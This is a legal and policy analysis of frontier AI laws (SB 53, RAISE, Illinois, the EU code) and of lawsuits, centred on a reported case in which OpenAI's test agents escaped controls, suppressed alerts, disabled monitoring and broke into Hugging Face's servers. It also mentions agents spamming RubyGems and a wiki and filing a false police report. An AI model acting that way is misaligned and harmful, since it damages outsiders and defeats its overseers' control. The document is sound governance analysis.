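California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The term covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, and the risk that a model will get around oversight while the company is using it internally. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

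New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it is the first state to require yearly outside audits. The table draws on the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate. The Illinois starting dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

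| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred |
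| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor presented the bill's shorter deadline as an improvement on California's. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had amended SB 53 to require yearly audits starting in 2030, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not include this requirement.

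The fines are small. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company these laws cover. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines, so a victim such as Hugging Face could not use SB 53 to claim a penalty from OpenAI.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine a model's maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

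The US federal government has relied on promises, including a voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. A company that breaks such a promise faces no statutory fine.

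### The incentive to promise little

Under all three state laws, a large developer risks a fine if it breaks its own framework. One objection is that this rewards vagueness. A promise to pause training when a model reaches a defined threshold is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. If two companies make these different promises but behave identically, only the one with the precise promise is in danger of a fine, and its lawyers will advise it to write less next time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

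Johnston was commenting on a dispute that tested the objection within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that it began in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

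OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests it hoped would serve as a substitute. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on a measure of autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

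The complaint had little public result. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. California did sue OpenAI in November, but the case centred on the Hugging Face incident. Xinhua reported that the state relied on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

The dispute supports the objection, because OpenAI defended itself by pointing to a defect in its own drafting. In contract law, judges commonly read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, a company would have nothing to gain from unclear wording. A court might hesitate, since judges also tend to read penal laws in favour of the accused. But they do so to protect people who could not tell what the law demanded, and a company can hardly say that of a text it wrote. SB 53 already excuses a mistaken statement about compliance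 if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to comply.

Interpreting unclear text against the company that wrote it does not help when a promise is clear but weak, so lawmakers have to set a minimum. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them, so a judge there has more reason to reject a framework made of generalities, and the objection is weaker against New York's law than California's. In both states, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so it cannot quietly weaken a promise. The fines are too small to influence drafting much, and companies probably worry more about bad publicity and private lawsuits. The objection supports legal minimums, but it is a poor reason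 to let companies ignore the promises they have made.

### What 480 incidents say about the codes

Mumtaz and colleagues examined whether records of AI failures show any trace of the duties in three existing codes. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They excluded scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, and kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned how organisations govern systems already in use.

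Their software then searched the reports on each incident for words suggesting compliance with any of nine provisions. Two are from the EU AI Act and concern monitoring a product after its release and reporting serious incidents. Five are from the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and cover matters such as monitoring, response and withdrawal. The other two are from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and concern automated decisions and data breaches. For each provision that applied, the software classed the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

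The study classed 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with the EU's monitoring duty, and found no sign of the required report in 82.9% of the cases serious enough to need one. Organisations had suspended or withdrawn the system in 57.5% of incidents, but mostly after the harm was public. For 92.2% of the 219 incidents that fell under the GDPR, there was too little evidence to reach a verdict. The sharpest contrast was between incidents noticed by the organisation's own monitoring, 87.5% of which at least partly met the EU's monitoring duty, and those noticed by outsiders, of which 5.3% did.

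The researchers warn that the database probably misses many incidents that companies catch and fix privately. The data include only 24 incidents caught by internal monitoring, and these may come from unusually well-run organisations. The researchers do not mention that their software counted how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so incidents caught by internal monitoring were bound to score well on the monitoring duty. This explains part of the gap between 87.5% and 5.3%.

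"Non-compliant" is also a misleading word for much of what the software found. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so nobody could have broken it in 2021, and a keyword search can find only what a journalist chose to mention. The researchers say they are not replacing legal judgment, and they leave comparing their coding with expert verdicts to later work. The 77.1% figure measures how often public reports contain no evidence of monitoring. It still matters to anyone judging a developer from outside, because rules about internal procedure are almost impossible to apply without internal records. The 92.2% of GDPR cases that the study could not classify are more direct evidence of this difficulty.

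### One deadline and one principle applied to the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is a fair test of what a rule can settle. Anyone applying it first has to decide whether the break-in was such an incident. The law's definition covers four kinds of event. Three of them require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage), and the break-in caused none of these.

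The remaining kind is a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count. This exception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, presumably not to bring out attempts to escape the company's own controls. The agents did get round those controls, but careful judges could differ on whether they did so deceptively and whether the risk of catastrophe was materially greater. Applying the deadline therefore depends on two rather vague standards.

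If the judge decides that the definition fits, the rule becomes precise, apart from the question of when OpenAI discovered the incident.

| If OpenAI discovered it on | California's 15 days ended on | New York's 72 hours would have ended on |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the agents' message channel | 12 July, during the break-in | 30 June |
| 5 July, when responders found agents in control of an internal service | 20 July | 8 July |
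| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its tests with the intrusion | 4 August | 23 July |

The dates in the table are a good argument for the shorter deadline. If New York's law had applied from 27 June, a state office would have had a report a week before OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. The EU's code fits the facts better than either state law because OpenAI had signed the code and a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to start the clock. Counted from 20 July, the code's five-day deadline fell on 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but it is less clear whether the code covers the research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

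Even a report filed on time would not have informed the public, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. According to the state's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company could leave a similar gap in public disclosure while meeting every reporting deadline in SB 53.

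The OECD's principle of safety applies to the same events much more directly. Under it, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks at any stage of their life cycle, including testing, and it applies even if nobody dies. It counts against OpenAI for running the test without a suitable monitor and for resuming after two warnings, neither of which the deadline covers. But it leaves open how much risk was reasonable. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", which if true would make the risk hard to defend. OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented.

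Officials have already used a standard this broad to reach a quick verdict. On 3 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's full chronology appeared, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states wrote to the company that it had "an obligation to act responsibly" and had committed "alarming misconduct". They asked it to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it was able to run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They did not specify what would count as showing this, so OpenAI's engineers could not have worked out from the letter when they might start again.

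A developer could run a reckless test and still meet California's deadline by reporting the damage on the fourteenth day, while a careful developer that reported on the sixteenth would break the law. Under the principle, the reckless developer acted wrongly, but the principle sets no reporting deadline. Against OpenAI, California chose to use its unfair competition law, which allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The state may have expected to prove many violations, or its lawyers may have thought it easier to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair than that the break-in met the definition of a critical safety incident.

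## How courts are judging AI developers

California's SB 53 does not fit the Hugging Face break-in well, because its drafters had to guess which kinds of incident to define. Judges in common-law countries can rule on new conduct without a statute, since negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. People have begun to sue AI developers for negligence and under some older and vaguer doctrines, but they have obtained few rulings of any kind.

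### Negligence and new conduct

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence. It would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. But the duty is this broad only for injury to people and damage to property. Much of Hugging Face's loss was staff time, specialists' fees and exposed data, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to prevent such losses.

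To decide whether OpenAI breached its duty of care, a judge or jury asks what a reasonable company would have done in its place. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring the industry's own safety standards is strong evidence of carelessness. Obeying a statute does not prove that a company was careful, so a developer could meet every deadline in SB 53 and still lose in court.

To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had taken the missing precaution. OpenAI's own estimate that its later monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach would help Hugging Face show this. The harm must also have been foreseeable, a concept that van der Merwe and colleagues call "somewhat nebulous and pliable", because judges sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable when they think liability would be unfair. Their own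 work is some evidence that the harm was foreseeable. In 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents got out of a test, they imagined a model writing a computer worm that escaped the test environment while a company's researchers were assessing the model's abilities, and they thought the company could plausibly be liable.

The software maintainer in the AISI incident would probably fail at the last stage, having refused the malicious code and lost little but time.

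### What an industry's habits count for

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Forecasters had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. Only one tug company supplied its boats with receivers, so the tugs' owners could say they had followed common practice.

The federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owners liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a radio receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, that a warning would have sent the tugs into shelter, and that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device. He thought that what people usually do is evidence of what they ought to do, but that judges have the last word, and that some precautions are so necessary that a company must take them even if none of its competitors does. American courts now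 generally treat custom this way. The main exception is medicine, where judges have usually let the profession's own practice set the standard.

Falling below industry custom therefore hurts a company more than matching it helps. It is not clear whether OpenAI matched custom or fell below it. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If most developers used monitors in tests as dangerous as ExploitGym, OpenAI fell below custom by running that test without a suitable one. If most did not, the claimant would need Hand's argument, which fits quite well. OpenAI already ran monitors on many of its training runs, so extending them to these tests was a modest step. But OpenAI could argue that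 nobody knew how reliably a monitor would catch hundreds of agents working together, whereas a radio's usefulness to a tug was well known in 1928.

### The case for negligence, and the main objection

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main legal doctrine for companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. One of his reasons is that a duty of reasonable care applies to all of a model's uses, whether it is writing software, advising a patient or acting as an agent. Other doctrines have gaps. For example, the special law on defective products may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

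His other main reason is that negligence lets a court count the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and are reluctant to add to the list. A developer that tests how well its model can hack gives the public knowledge that it cannot charge for. If it also had to pay for every accident, it might do less testing than the public would want.

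The strongest objection to negligence is that the victim has to prove carelessness, and the company holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own logs, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). It could not learn from those logs what OpenAI's on-call staff had decided on 27 June. Gabriel Weil, another American legal scholar, argues for strict liability, under which the victim has to prove only that the system caused the damage.

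Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability law. If a new kettle explodes in ordinary use, a jury may infer that it was defective without knowing which part failed. He would likewise let a claimant reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly falls short of the safe performance people may legitimately expect. He would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Hugging Face would benefit from both changes, since breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it.

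This largely meets the objection for break-ins. It does less for a person who followed a chatbot's bad advice, which may not resemble any crime, and courts would have to adopt both changes before anyone could rely on them. Strict liability also has a drawback for anyone who wants developers' conduct judged, because a court can order a company to pay even if it did nothing wrong, and so need not rule on what its staff decided.

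Ramakrishnan also warns that the risk of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. California's suit against OpenAI shows how this could happen. The Associated Press reported that the state cited OpenAI's own disclosure that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, along with an OpenAI research paper on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably tell it to publish less. This discouraging effect is one reason Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits cannot replace regulation that applies before harm occurs.

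### What judges have decided so far

Lawyers most often cite the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the claims, including those for negligence and defective design. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's replies were speech protected by the US Constitution.

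On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. Judge Conway therefore did not find that Character Technologies had been careless. The House of Lords also assumed May Donoghue's story was true, but its ruling on the manufacturer's duty bound the judges below it because it was the highest court in the country. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and would not bind Judge Conway in a later case, though other judges may find her reasoning persuasive.

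In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before the case reached a jury. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares this wave of lawsuits with those that changed the tobacco industry.

*Raine v. OpenAI* has contributed less law than *Garcia*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product. Ramakrishnan's list of the first suits over foundation models cites a ruling for *Garcia* but only the complaint for *Raine*. A verdict for the parents would not bind other judges, because the case is in a trial court. It would also not contain a ratio, because juries do not explain their verdicts.

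California has also assigned a group of AI cases to one trial judge, who will handle the questions they share. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, developers are likely to argue there that the usual test for a defective design does not suit language models, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. The coordination saves work and prevents contradictory rulings within the group, but gives the judge no authority over judges elsewhere. Appeal courts do not appear to have ruled yet on how much care the developer of a general-purpose model owes to people it harms.

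### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco's trial court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 others yet to be identified. The suit does not rely on negligence.

The state's first claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. A public official can ask a court to order whoever is causing the nuisance to stop. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and so endangered everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state argues that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's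 experiments.

Much of the complaint describes a pattern beyond the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes reported that, according to the state, OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages in May and June to RubyGems, a software distribution site, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. If the state can prove that OpenAI knew of these events at the time, the company will find it much harder to describe the July attack as unforeseeable.

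The state's second claim is for deception under California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, and that the company broke its own internal policies. A judge compares what OpenAI promised with what it did, much as under SB 53, and does not have to decide how much risk a safety test is worth.

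The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, restore or give up money gained from the practices, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. These remedies would probably not cover Hugging Face's repair costs, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He added that it would keep working with the attorney general.

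The complaint about being singled out is a weak legal defence. A driver caught speeding cannot escape a fine because other drivers were speeding too, and Hand's ruling on the tugs held that following common practice does not rule out negligence. The complaint may even help the state, because a danger that every major laboratory had identified was foreseeable. It is stronger as an argument about fairness, since a court order that binds only OpenAI could leave its competitors free to run the same tests, and the public might be little safer.

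Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a broader suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that several developers' agents attacked or misused outside systems, and that one of these agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But unlike the attorney general, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law has to show that it lost money or property itself.

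*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's comparison of the case to those involving other products: "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple". Companies, in his account, must not build or test dangerous things without safeguards. A manufacturer's duties to the users of its cars and toys come from cases like *MacPherson* and concern products it has sold. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, and Hugging Face was not using it. A car company testing a prototype on a public road would be a closer comparison and would support Bonta's point better.

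### Lead paint and opioids

Public nuisance has a mixed record against large companies. The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick traces the modern suits to the 1990s, when states sued tobacco companies and obtained settlements of $246 billion. Kendrick also counts hundreds of actions against various industries, most of them unsuccessful. *What Evolution of Public Nuisance Claims Means for Cos* (2021), a review by the law firm Covington, notes that the leading American summary of injury law calls nuisance an "inapt vehicle" for complaints about harmful products, and that most courts have rejected such suits.

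California's courts are the best-known exception. In *People v. ConAgra*, a group of cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when it was legal. The trial judge ordered them to pay $1.15 billion to make the homes safe. In 2017 the state's Court of Appeal upheld the finding of nuisance but limited it to older houses, and the companies later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's highest court had rejected a similar claim in 2008. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, cites the California case as an example of plaintiffs stretching nuisance law.

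Courts also split over opioid makers' liability. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson at trial, but the state's highest court overturned the award in 2021, partly because the company did not control the pills after selling them. That same year, a New York jury found another opioid maker liable for a public nuisance.

The traditional doctrine fits OpenAI more easily than a paint company in one respect. OpenAI's own staff were running the agents during the attack on Hugging Face, so the company cannot say that the danger had left its control. The state's difficulty is showing interference with a public right, because Hugging Face's servers are private property and a burglary of one firm is not normally a public nuisance. Bonta has to persuade the judge that the tests threatened internet users at large, which is why the complaint gives so much space to other incidents.

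*ConAgra* binds the judge hearing the case, because California's trial judges must follow the published decisions of the state's appeal courts. OpenAI can argue that its case is different because the paint companies had promoted a product for a use they knew was dangerous, while OpenAI was running a safety test. The state can reply that the appeal court cared about what the companies knew, and that OpenAI had removed the safeguards from models it knew could hack. A judge in Oklahoma would consider the same arguments under the opposite precedent.

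### Why many lawsuits leave few precedents

| Case | Stage reached | Whom the ruling binds |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal trial judge refused to dismiss in 2025; settled in 2026 | No later judge |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Filed in a California trial court in 2025 | No later judge, whatever the trial court rules |
| *California v. OpenAI* | Filed in a California trial court in November 2026 | No later judge unless an appeal court rules |
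| *People v. ConAgra* | California Court of Appeal, 2017 | Trial judges in California |
| Oklahoma's suit against Johnson & Johnson | State's highest court, 2021 | Judges in Oklahoma |

Settlement keeps more cases from reaching judgment than anything else. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the two sides settle the vast majority of viable claims, because a trial is slow and expensive for both. Unlike the family suing it, a developer also expects to face more suits of the same kind, so it may pay generously to end a case that it might lose on appeal, and fight the cases that are likely to produce a helpful precedent. A settlement can compensate a family or change a product, but it doesn't establish that the developer did wrong or set a precedent for later judges.

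American injury law also differs from state to state, as it does on whether gun makers are liable for shootings. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT on ten counts, including negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and deceived adults. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that these states had shared lawyers and used long identical passages but filed separately. Eight courts could therefore give eight different answers to nearly the same complaint, and none would bind the others. Federal courts do not solve this, because a federal judge deciding a negligence claim like Garcia's has to apply the state's law, and the state's own courts remain free to disagree.

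Judges commonly let companies keep trade secrets and internal messages confidential while the two sides exchange documents, and if the case settles, much of that material may never become public. Later claimants then have to start their investigations over, and anyone comparing a new case with the old one has only the allegations to work with.

Slow litigation matters more for AI than for paint. A claim can take years, sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. By the time an appeal court rules on how a developer monitored a 2026 model, developers may be testing models for which that monitoring would be plainly inadequate. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that slowness also gives claimants some leverage, because companies will take precautions to avoid years of litigation.

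### What a court can compel

The outside investigators at OpenAI saw what the company agreed to show them, but a court can order it to hand over internal messages and can question its staff under oath. These powers matter most for the facts that decide the verdict, such as who left the early warnings out of the July statements. The two sides already differ on a simpler fact, how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The complaint refers to OpenAI's claim that it learned of this from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to a new alert.

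Forcing a developer to hand over evidence takes longer than it might seem. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the judge sides with the state, the court can order a fuller answer and punish a refusal.

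In a trial each side can also challenge the other's account. Arras's story of the patient with tuberculosis changed once somebody added what the hospital staff had left out, and a claimant's lawyer has the job of looking for such omissions. OpenAI's lawyers would do the same to the state's account, and could ask, for example, how many of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted had affected an outsider. Unlike the outside investigators, a cross-examining lawyer doesn't have to worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

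A court's order is enforceable. The fifteen state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could only ask it to stop its advanced hacking tests. A judge who ruled for California could forbid such tests unless OpenAI used a specified kind of monitor, and could fine the company for disobeying. The order would bind only OpenAI, but its engineers would know exactly what they had to do before restarting a test.

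## Who could judge AI developers outside the courts

A body outside the courts could judge an AI developer even if nobody sued or the parties settled. The American engineering profession and the social media company Meta already have panels that judge conduct against a written code and keep a record of past cases. Other organisations examine AI developers but do not issue verdicts.

### Five tests for an adjudicator

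An adjudicator is a person or body with authority to give a verdict on conduct. Five tests help to compare the candidates:

- authority: the developer must obey the verdict or suffer for ignoring it;
- access to the facts: the body can get internal records and question staff, even if the developer objects;
- independence: the developer does not choose, pay or dismiss the judges, and the judges had no part in the events;
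- published reasons: anyone can read which facts counted on each side and why one side won;
- power to bind: later judges must follow the ruling or distinguish it.

A body that applies detailed rules can work without the power to bind later judges, because they can read the same rules. Casuists need published reasons, because they cannot compare a new case with an unexplained verdict. A system of precedent needs both published reasons and the power to bind later judges.

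Access to a developer's records can conflict with independence. A body that cannot compel a developer to share its records sees them only with the developer's permission, so it has a reason to judge gently if it hopes to see them again. A legal power to demand records removes most of this conflict.

### The engineers' Board of Ethical Review

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The society's president appoints seven licensed members, who give opinions on how its code of ethics applies to particular situations. NSPE (2021) reported more than 500 cases.

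In NSPE's case *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer has to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater system. The mentor who used to check the engineer's drafts has retired. The engineer feeds the client's information into AI software that is new to the market, then checks the resulting report closely against journal articles but gives the designs only a cursory look. The client finds misaligned dimensions in the designs, which also lack safety features that local regulations require.

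The board answered three questions, using both its code and its earlier cases.

| Question | Main code provisions | Earlier case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to draft the report with AI? | Competence, control of the work, client confidentiality, giving credit | 90-6 | Partly. The checking was thorough, but the engineer lacked permission to share the client's data and left out technical citations |
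| Was it ethical to draft the designs with AI? | Control of the work, public safety | 98-3 | Using the tool was acceptable, but sealing designs after so little supervision was not |
| Did the engineer have to tell the client about the AI? | Giving credit | 83-3 | No, unless the contract required it |

In Case 90-6 the board allowed engineers to sign documents made with computer-aided drafting, provided that they or people under their direction had prepared them. In Case 98-3 an engineer with no experience of designing buildings bought a CD-ROM that promised to make design as easy as clicking a mouse, and started selling design services. The board distinguished Case 98-3 from the AI case because the engineer using AI was competent. But it still applied the earlier case's maxim that technology must never replace an engineer's judgment, and found that the engineer using AI had broken it. The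 board started from a code but reasoned much as a casuist would, by comparing the new case with earlier ones.

The opinion is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board wrote that AI had shaped the documents so much that the rule on giving credit warranted telling the client. In its conclusion, it found no obligation to tell the client and only encouraged engineers to consider it. A lawyer looking for the reasoning that decided the case would probably choose the conclusion, because it answers the question the board had asked. An engineer who read only the discussion would think disclosure was required. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the reprint of the opinion in the society's magazine, adds to the confusion by citing the CD-ROM case for the duty to give credit. This is probably a mistake, since that case was about competence.

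The board also reasoned that putting the client's information into an open-source program was "tantamount" to making it public. This doesn't follow. Open-source means that anyone may read and reuse the program's code, and a copy running on the engineer's own computer wouldn't disclose the information. A panel judging AI developers would need members who notice such errors, because later panels would repeat them.

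The board was judging someone who used an AI system. It did not consider whether the drafting tool's maker had acted wrongly, although the tool had produced designs without the safety features. The standard it applied requires the engineer in charge to take part in the work from beginning to end, not just review the result. By analogy, that standard fits AISI, which ran other companies' models with nobody watching closely, better than it fits Anthropic, which had trained one of them.

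Opinions that interpret a code can also become outdated. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 "may no longer be valid" because the code and the law have changed since. The society once banned engineers from competing on price. After a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a court order struck out the ban as a breach of antitrust law, along with every opinion interpreting it. A panel that AI companies set up among themselves could face a similar challenge if its rulings limited how they compete. If a panel applied the companies' own safety frameworks, its rulings would also become outdated quickly, since companies can amend those frameworks whenever they like. The panel could reduce this problem by recording whether each ruling depended on particular wording or on a principle likely to remain in the next version.

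The engineers' board does well at publishing its reasons, but it would have little authority over an AI developer. Its code applies to individuals, so it could criticise an engineer at OpenAI but not the company. It also takes the facts as given, so it couldn't settle most of the dispute over the Hugging Face incident, which is about who knew what.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more authority, because the company agreed in advance to obey some of its rulings. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and issued its first rulings in early 2021.

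The Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require Meta to carry out a ruling on a particular post within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's wider policy recommendations within 60 days, but need not adopt them. It has implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations the Board made between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

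The Oversight Board's charter gives the Board's past decisions some weight in its later cases and much less weight with Meta. The Board should treat an earlier decision as "highly persuasive" when the facts and policies are substantially similar (Oversight Board, 2023). This is weaker than common-law precedent, since members who think an earlier decision was mistaken can apparently depart from it without showing that the cases differ. Meta must look for "identical content with parallel context" on its platforms and apply the ruling there too, if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity.

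*Meta's Oversight Board* (Wong and Floridi, 2022) criticises the way the Board's rulings extend to similar cases, because Meta itself decides whether a case is similar enough and whether applying the ruling is feasible. A company that lost a case could avoid applying the ruling to others by pointing to a trivial difference between them or overstating the difficulty.

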